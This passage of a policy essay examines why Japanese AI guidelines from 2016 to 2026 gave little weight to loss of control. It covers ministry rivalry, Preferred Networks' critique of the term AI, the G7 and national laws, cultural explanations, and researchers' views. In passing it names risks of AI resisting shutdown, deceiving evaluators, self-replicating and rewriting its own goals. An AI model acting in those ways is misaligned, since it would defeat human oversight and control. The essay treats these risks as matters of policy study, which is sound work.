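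Another interviewee disagreed and saw the phrase as an expression of Japanese thought. Yoshinaga describes a more peaceful relationship between the ministries, with the communications ministry responsible for principles and public trust and the economy ministry responsible for industry and for putting the principles into practice. Both descriptions could be accurate, because ministries often settle a dispute by dividing the work.

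The documents offer some support for the claim of rivalry. The communications ministry's study group measured AI progress by how connected systems were rather than how capable. The one principle the ministry's experts added in 2017, collaboration, was about making systems work together, a familiar subject for officials who oversee telephone networks. This emphasis helped the experts notice failures that spread between systems, but made it easier to overlook a very capable system on a single computer.

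But rivalry could just as easily have made loss of control more prominent, because a ministry that wants to take charge of a new field gains from showing that the field has new dangers and needs guidelines. The communications ministry was the first to raise the subject. When the discussion moved to the Cabinet Office in 2018, the ministry could no longer decide how much attention the subject got. Rivalry may therefore help to explain both the early interest and the later decline, although the evidence for it is one person's account.

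### Preferred Networks and the three meanings of AI

Preferred Networks, the Tokyo company where the council member Hiroshi Maruyama worked, made the clearest Japanese argument for leaving AGI aside. In its opinion to the Cabinet Office's council, dated 7 May 2018, the company complained that people were using one word for very different things.

The meaning of AI had kept changing since the field began as an attempt to understand intelligence by building machines that imitate it. Early researchers worked on search and on analysing sentences, and their methods are now so ordinary in computing that few people call them AI. Later researchers studied ways to represent knowledge, which also became part of ordinary programming. The company expected the same to happen to deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data. It therefore asked the council to specify which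 systems each discussion was about, and distinguished three possibilities.

The first was AGI, which Preferred Networks described as AI that can solve unknown problems flexibly and creatively. It called such AI a hypothesis and wrote that nobody could yet see how to make it technically feasible. As an example of the wrong approach, it cited a story by a team at the communications ministry about a family living with humanlike AI robots between 2030 and 2040. The company accepted that discussing AGI had some value. But it warned that fiction is so easy to discuss that it may distract people from the real risks, and it asked for more concrete scenarios.

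The second possibility was that the council meant information systems in general. The company objected that the ministry's 2017 definition, software that learns and changes during use, covers ordinary software. A Japanese keyboard program reorders its suggestions based on what the user has typed before, and an online shop changes what it displays to earn more from each customer. The company argued that if the council meant systems like these, it should drop the word "AI" and write principles for information systems.

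The third was statistical machine learning, including deep learning. The company considered this a completely new way to build software, because engineers supply examples instead of writing every rule. It wanted specialists who understood the technology to discuss it, and it supported creating an engineering discipline for such systems. In that case, the company argued, the council should write about a society full of "inductively developed information systems" instead of an "AI society".

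Preferred Networks concluded that each kind of AI had its own risks and benefits, and that Japan needed a separate strategy for each. Applying an argument about one kind to another could mean losing benefits or missing risks.

The company was right about many cases. A loan-scoring program can treat applicants unfairly, but it will not resist being switched off, so rules to stop robots from rebelling would not help the applicants. The council seems to have been partly persuaded, since it adopted Maruyama's broad definition but kept the word "AI".

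The best reply is that the three kinds were less separate than they looked. Statistical machine learning could itself lead to AGI, and a group that discussed the two separately could miss the connection. The ministry's experts had made a similar point in 2017, when they declined to exclude AGI because many people saw no sharp line between specialised and general AI. The company's objection to fiction was also a reason to write better scenarios rather than drop the subject. The company itself had asked for concrete scenarios, and the ministry's study group had shown in 2016 that officials could write them.

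By late 2026, the company's claim about AGI no longer holds. General-purpose models built with statistical machine learning can write software, answer medical questions and do original mathematics. Whether they already count as AGI depends partly on how much weight one gives to physical work and long unsupervised projects. But the company's third category now offers a visible technical path to AGI.

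Preferred Networks' criticism of the ministry's story was more successful. The AI that worries governments in 2026 is mostly software that works over networks, and a debate about humanlike household robots would have been poor preparation for it.

### Policy from 2023 to 2026

Governments began to take advanced AI more seriously in 2023. That July, the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) described a broad expert consensus that governments should plan for the possibility of AGI and reduce its risks well in advance. In May 2024, the OECD revised its 2019 recommendation to say that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI that may cause undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The Japanese ministry's secretariat had suggested something very similar in December 2016.

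Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and started the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks about the most advanced AI systems. By December the G7 countries had agreed on eleven principles and a code of conduct for developers. In the code, they asked developers to pay attention to models that copy themselves or train other models, and to events that could set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. The Japanese experts had named self-replication and spreading failures years earlier. The code is voluntary and contains no test for deciding when a system is too dangerous to release. According to Yoshinaga, 58 countries and regions had joined a group of supporters by October 2025.

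Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 to develop methods and standards for evaluating AI. The institute's first evaluation guide, from later that year, lists ten aspects of safety, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness and security, but not loss of control. In December 2025 the government planned to double the institute's staff (Asia News Network, *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*, 2025). More staff would make it easier for the institute to test for deception or resistance to shutdown, if it chose to.

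The communications and economy ministries published their joint AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. Controllability is not one of the ten main principles, but under safety the ministries asked companies to ensure, where necessary, that people can control their AI. They also included the Hiroshima principles for companies working with the most advanced systems. Yoshinaga suggests reviving the controllability principle of 2017 because AI is becoming more autonomous. That would make control more prominent, but in 2017 developers were asked only to "pay attention" to it, so the principle would add little without a stronger verb.

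Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took effect on 1 September 2025, sets no penalties for breaking it. Ministries can ask companies for information, analyse cases in which misuse harmed people's rights or interests, issue guidance, and do research to support safe development. These powers are better suited to fraud with faked voices than to a model that tries to avoid being switched off in a laboratory, where it may not have harmed anyone yet. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, said the law should make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

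The Cabinet adopted its first plan under the Act that December. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) states the aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reported the government's warning that Japan was behind even some smaller economies in developing AI and that the gap was growing. The government had used much the same argument in 2019.

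Officials were already revising the plan six months later because AI was advancing so quickly. According to Adnkronos' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), the draft of June 2026 emphasised the growing danger of cyberattacks and was written with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The government also described AI as becoming something that can drive decisions, whereas the Social Principles had called it a tool. The revised version, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), still lists governance third of four policy areas, after deployment and development.

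Cyberattacks are mainly a problem of people misusing AI, but the revision still shows that Japanese officials can respond quickly to a capability a company has demonstrated. It is weaker evidence that they would act on a danger nobody has demonstrated yet.

### Explanations that survive the later evidence

If one of these pressures had been enough to keep loss of control out of Japanese policy, the subject should have stayed out while that pressure lasted.

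| Explanation | Situation in 2023–2026 | What it still explains |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing and slow growth | Unchanged | The hopeful tone |
| Burdens on developers and soft law | Largely unchanged | The lack of firm duties |
| ELSI | Still in the government's 2022 AI strategy | Late attention to new dangers |
| Agreement with the US and China | Less important in the G7 | The dropped military principle, and perhaps some caution in 2019 |
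| Rivalry between ministries | Joint guidelines, and a headquarters under the prime minister | The early focus on networks |
| Belief that AGI was remote | Much weaker | Silence about AGI in 2019 |

Japan still had an ageing population and a preference for soft law in 2023, when it led the G7 talks that produced a warning about self-replicating models. These two pressures were therefore not enough to exclude catastrophic risk from policy discussions. They better explain why, nine years after the 2017 draft, Japan still had no general law requiring developers to show they could stop their systems.

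The belief that AGI was remote best explains why Japan's 2019 guidelines did not discuss catastrophic risk, because that belief weakened at about the time the subject returned to Japanese policy. But other governments became interested at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much Japan was responding to the technology and how much to its partners.

AGI had also seemed remote in 2016, but the ministry's study group still wrote about it, probably because of the kind of document it was writing. Its provisional report could include a scenario about stray robots without anyone having to agree with it. The Cabinet Office's council was writing principles for the government to adopt and other countries to accept, which made a remote danger easy to leave out.

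## Cultural reasons and the views of Japanese AI researchers

Many writers explain Japan's calm about AI through its culture. They argue that Japanese people grow up with friendly robots in comics, see spirits in objects, and expect to live alongside intelligent machines rather than fight them. This may explain some of public opinion, but it explains much less about the official guidelines, because the drafters took up loss of control in 2016 and gave it less attention by 2019, while Japan's religious traditions and popular comics did not change.

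### Friendly robots and spirits in objects

Jecker and Nakazawa (2022), in *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics*, make a full case for the cultural explanation, starting with fiction. The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a Czech play of 1921 in which a robot orders the others to exterminate humanity, and Western films such as *The Terminator* repeated the theme. The Japanese cartoonist Osamu Tezuka knew the play, but in 1951 he created Mighty Atom (Astro Boy in English), a robot boy who protects people. Doraemon, a helpful robot cat, followed in 1970.

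Their second argument is religious. In Shinto, gods can live in mountains, trees and sewing needles, and the Buddhist roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots must have "buddha-nature" too. Christianity, by contrast, places people above everything else on earth, so a machine that rivals them threatens that position.

If Japanese officials shared these expectations, they would picture advanced AI as a colleague or family member. Few would think of AI turning against people, so nobody would have to suppress the subject.

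Jecker and Nakazawa also apply the argument to ethics guidelines, using a review of 84 documents from around the world. Most of these endorsed transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Jecker and Nakazawa call these values precautionary and Western, and associate Japan with more hopeful ones such as trust and solidarity. But the communications ministry's list of April 2016 is about as cautious as any Western list, since six of its eight principles, including transparency and controllability, are precautionary in this sense.

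### Yamakawa's eight reasons

In the online discussion *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, Hiroshi Yamakawa, who works on AGI modelled on the brain, listed eight reasons why Japan tends to be passive about existential risk. He classed four as cultural: the ideal of coexistence with AI, deference to superiors, a preference for specific situations over abstract argument, and agile governance. The others were doubt that AGI is feasible, the difficulty of taking such an enormous risk seriously, the language barrier, and other countries' low expectations of Japan.

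Deference is hard to test, because people who keep quiet to please their superiors leave no record. Koichi Hori, the ministry's technical adviser, came close to leaving one in his essay *What Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Be?* (2016), where he wrote that he could tell the government committee it was meaningless, "but I am not so brave". He then attached the essay to his slides for that committee, in which he asked whether guidelines made sense when American companies were already so far ahead. The essay also discusses human extinction, so his caution didn't stop him from raising the subject.

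A Tokyo lawyer in the online discussion agreed with Yamakawa about abstract arguments. He thought few people in Japan would act on a tiny probability of one specific disaster, but many would accept that AI is very likely to disrupt society and that the government should learn more about it. This preference for concrete cases could explain why the ministry's study group wrote about hijacked robots and drivers who lacked practice in 2016, but it doesn't explain why later drafters stopped writing such scenarios.

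The drafters cited Bostrom and other English-language research in 2016, so the language barrier cannot have mattered much to them. It may matter more to the public, but *The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers*, by members of a Tokyo AI safety group, pointed out that web browsers already translate English-language material. The group's members thought the field lacked an explanation of why British and American views on AI were relevant in Japan.

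Another participant in the first discussion also showed low expectations, asking whether Japan mattered when most progress came from the United States. Such expectations may discourage Japanese researchers from joining foreign debates, but they did not stop the Japanese government from starting and leading the G7's discussion of AI principles in 2016.

### What the surveys show

The philosopher Makoto Kureha tested the cultural explanation in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots", 2021). He distinguished believing that an object has a soul from being friendly towards it. Someone who angrily hits the television because the picture is bad treats it like a living thing without being friendly. In Japanese folklore, old tools that acquire spirits sometimes curse people.

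Kureha found some evidence for the belief in souls. In two surveys, Japanese students were more likely than European or American ones to say that objects can have a soul or spirit. He found much less evidence of special friendliness in four comparisons by the research teams of Bartneck, Nomura, MacDorman and Haring:

| Study | Who answered | Attitudes to robots |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck, 2007 | People in seven countries, online | Americans were the most positive; the Japanese were less positive than expected |
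| Nomura, 2008 | Students in Japan, South Korea and the US | The Japanese had weaker impressions, good or bad |
| MacDorman, 2009 | University teachers in Japan and the US | The Japanese were more positive in a questionnaire, but not in a test of automatic reactions |
| Haring, 2014 | Students in Japan and Europe | Both groups were equally positive |

The 2009 result suggests that some Japanese respondents wanted to seem fonder of robots than they were. Students and university teachers may also not represent their countries. Japanese respondents liked humanlike robots more than Europeans did in both the 2014 study and a later comparison with Britain, so this difference is better supported.

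Survey results about AI are also mixed. Jecker and Nakazawa cite a 2020 Pew Research Center report in which 65% of Japanese respondents thought AI had been good for society, compared with 47% of Americans. Japan had the lowest figure of the five Asian publics they list as most favourable.

Five years later, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. Its *How People Around the World View AI* reports that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited. New Space Economy's *What Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 55% of people in Japan were equally concerned and excited, an ambivalent response that hardly shows a love of machines.

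The market research firm Ipsos found a gloomier mood in a survey of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan. Stanford University published the results in a report in spring 2025. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* calls Japanese opinion in that report "strikingly pessimistic".

*My Boss the Computer* (2021), a study of attitudes towards AI managers, provides the clearest support for the cultural explanation. Of the Japanese respondents, 36% (103 of roughly 286) were worried or neutral about having an AI manager, compared with 75% of Europeans and North Americans. The study combined worried and neutral answers, so these figures do not show how many people were worried.

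None of these results measures fear of losing control of AI. Someone can expect AI to ruin their job without ever having thought about superintelligence, or be happy to work for an AI manager and still want people to be able to switch it off.

### How old the tradition is

Even where Japanese people do like robots, they may have come to like them only recently. *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (Šabanović, 2014) cites historical research showing that popular images of the 1930s depicted threatening robots arriving from abroad. Exhibitors now present the mechanical dolls of the Edo period (1600–1867) as the ancestors of modern robots, but the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity before interest in them revived in the 1960s.

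Government and industry have also promoted the friendly image of robots. Šabanović describes the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, where more than 22 million visitors could see about a hundred robots cleaning, giving directions and looking after children. The economy ministry was planning to make "partner robots" a growth industry. Foreigners have also contributed to this image. Schneider and Yu (2025), in *AI Imaginaries in Asia*, give the example of *The Creator*, a 2023 Hollywood film about a war between a West that fears technology and an East that welcomes AI.

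Officials may have been optimistic about AI because the public loved robots, but they also had economic reasons to encourage that affection. If they did encourage it, economic interests partly explain both the friendly image of robots and the hopeful guidelines.

Attitudes that look cultural can also have practical causes. In the 1980s, Japanese factory workers gave industrial robots names and accepted them with little protest. Kureha notes that many of these workers also had jobs for life, so the robots did not threaten their wages. People can be less welcoming of robots in family life. According to *Global AI Ethics* (2019), most Japanese families are rather unwilling to let robots care for elderly relatives.

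### Open to human-level AI, without alarm

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, spoke at a symposium in Tokyo in October 2017. She reported in *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium* (Krakovna, 2017) that Japanese researchers seemed more open than Western ones to discussing human-level AI and consciousness. Most were curious about long-term problems but more interested in near-term ethics. This is one visitor's impression of one event, but it is some evidence that AGI was not taboo in Japan.

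Several of the people there soon had a chance to influence policy. The Cabinet Office's list of council members for the Social Principles includes Yamakawa, Hiroshi Nakagawa, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist who heads the AI company Araya. At the event, Kanai and Kuniyoshi had sat on a panel that encouraged researchers not to avoid philosophical questions such as how to define consciousness. Nakagawa and Krakovna had sat on another, which concluded that both near-term and long-term problems deserved work.

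The council had members who knew about AGI, so Yamakawa's point about awareness cannot fully explain why the Social Principles omit it. But Yamakawa and Kanai were only two of 25 members, and the council was writing for the next few years. Their interest in building advanced AI would not necessarily have led either of them to press for warnings about it.

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the main association of AI researchers, showed the same openness in its 2017 ethics code. In Article 9, it requires AI to follow the code as the JSAI's human members do if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the ethics committee and later joined the Cabinet Office's council, compared the article to Asimov's laws of robotics in a statement for the JSAI (2017). He wrote that people who had grown up with Astro Boy and Doraemon could easily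 imagine AI as part of society.

Taken literally, Article 9 would require an AI to help people control it and to report its own dangerous flaws, because Article 5 makes members responsible for keeping AI under control and Article 7 requires them to warn society of potential danger. The society did not explain how to build such an AI, or what to do about one whose goals did not include joining society. Matsuo wrote that the article was meant to start a discussion, and the society had no immediate plans to enforce the code.

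The code also treats danger mainly as something people cause. Its preamble warns that AI could harm society through "abuse or misuse", which would cover a criminal with a hacked drone but not a system that pursues the wrong goal by itself. Matsuo also wanted to reassure the public, and quoted a speaker who said the code would show that AI researchers were "not mad scientists". An association with that aim has little reason to publicise the worst possible effects of its members' work.

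This helps explain why openness to advanced AI did not lead to fear of catastrophe. A researcher can expect human-level AI without thinking that it will escape control, or that an escape would be irreversible. Someone who sees AI as a future member of society will also tend to ask first about its rights and duties.

Japanese researchers' priorities were probably not unusual. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named an existential threat from out-of-control AI as their greatest worry. A researcher could consider extinction a serious risk and still worry more about something else, but the figure suggests that the priorities of Japanese researchers need no explanation specific to Japan.

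### Hori and Kurihara on fear of AI

Hori took fears about AI seriously. His essay lists 17, ordered from the most abstract to the most concrete, beginning with human extinction and ending with how often AI will fail. He had discussed the list with experts and ordinary citizens, many of whom asked first about love between a person and an AI.

Hori had also heard quite a few people say they could accept human extinction through AI as natural evolution. He disagreed, because people invent AI and it is natural for them to want to survive. But he thought humanity might need AI to get through some other crisis, such as an environmental one.

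He called controllability the most important of his four proposed guidelines for AI, and as an engineer he could hardly believe that any colleague would accept an uncontrollable machine. On his slides he asked whether the singularity was not, by definition, the point at which control fails. In response, he proposed "guardian AI", a kind of more intelligent antivirus software that would watch other systems and that each person could adapt to their own wishes.

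Comparing guardian AI to antivirus software is useful, but it also shows a weakness in the idea. Antivirus software can miss a new virus until its makers have studied it, but the owner of an infected computer can usually restore it from a backup. Guardian AI would have no second chance if the first serious failure were permanent.

Hori may have worried less about that case because he did not expect a single superintelligence. He expected many small devices, spread through society, to form one distributed intelligence together with people. He mainly feared that complicated connections between them would produce results nobody had predicted.

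Satoshi Kurihara, who had proposed the "AI ranch" to the ministry's subcommittee, was more sceptical of popular fears. In *AI脅威論の正体と人とAIとの共生*, an article for the ministry's journal about the "AI threat" and coexistence with AI, he described current AI as a tool, an extension of the pocket calculator. He blamed much of the anxiety on science fiction and on the word "intelligence". He also argued that people who use AI, rather than AI itself, take other people's jobs.

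He found it odd that drafters treated controllability as a problem unique to AI, since no engineer understands every line of a modern operating system. Like Hori, he thought AI would have to monitor AI, and he regretted that this left people less and less room to intervene. His comparison shows that the problem is old, but not that it is harmless, because an AI system may choose its own way of reaching a goal, which an operating system doesn't do.

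Kurihara recognised this difference. He defined an autonomous system as one that has its own goal and chooses how to achieve it, which excludes a robot vacuum cleaner. Such systems would be harder to control than tools, and he wrote that they must never rewrite their own goals. He still wanted Japan to build them, partly because of the ideal of coexistence, since he thought AI needs autonomy to work well alongside people. He also thought that Japan was behind in machine learning but not in this field.

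Kurihara also warned that simple tools can get out of control in groups. For example, if most share-trading programs sell when prices fall quickly, a few that react to bad news on Twitter can lower the price, causing the others to sell and the market to crash within moments, even though every program did what its maker intended. He feared the same effect among armed drones.

Neither Hori nor Kurihara fits the cultural explanation well. Hori wanted AI to strengthen human abilities, not replace people. Kurihara noticed that people who see a robot dog as conscious may start to fear that it will hurt them, so seeing a mind in a machine can cause alarm as easily as affection. Both expected direct human control to weaken, and each proposed a technical substitute for it.

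### Public attitudes and official texts

Culture may help to explain why many Japanese people like humanlike robots and why some might accept an AI manager. The evidence that it explains the official texts is weaker. The Cabinet Office calls AI a tool, a view Jecker and Nakazawa consider typically Western. Its principles include the hope that people will "evolve together with AI development", but they never mention Japan's religious traditions.

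Culture may have had more influence on the kind of danger officials imagined. The robots in *R.U.R.* exterminate humanity, whereas the stray robots in the ministry's 2016 scenario, discarded like unwanted pets, ask for political rights. The ministry's experts and the AI society both imagined machines that wanted a place in human society. People who imagine such machines are less likely to think of extinction, but the experts still proposed limits on AI that might rebel.

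Later events also show that researchers can hold the ideal of coexistence with AI and still be seriously concerned about its risks. In March 2023, Kanai's company co-hosted the first Japan AI Alignment Conference to explain the problem of controlling AI to Japanese researchers. By June 2024, slides by Takahashi (2024) listed Kanai as a co-founder and Yamakawa as a director of the AI Alignment Network, a group that works on the risks between AI and humanity.

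Yamakawa and two colleagues have since proposed a field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis. It would study how humanity could survive, and keep as many of its present values as possible, in a world dominated by a superintelligence. Shoka Kadoi, who started the online discussion about alignment in Japan, connects this kind of question with the country's animist and polytheist tradition, which supposedly kept Japanese researchers from worrying about superintelligence but has also given some of them a way to study it.
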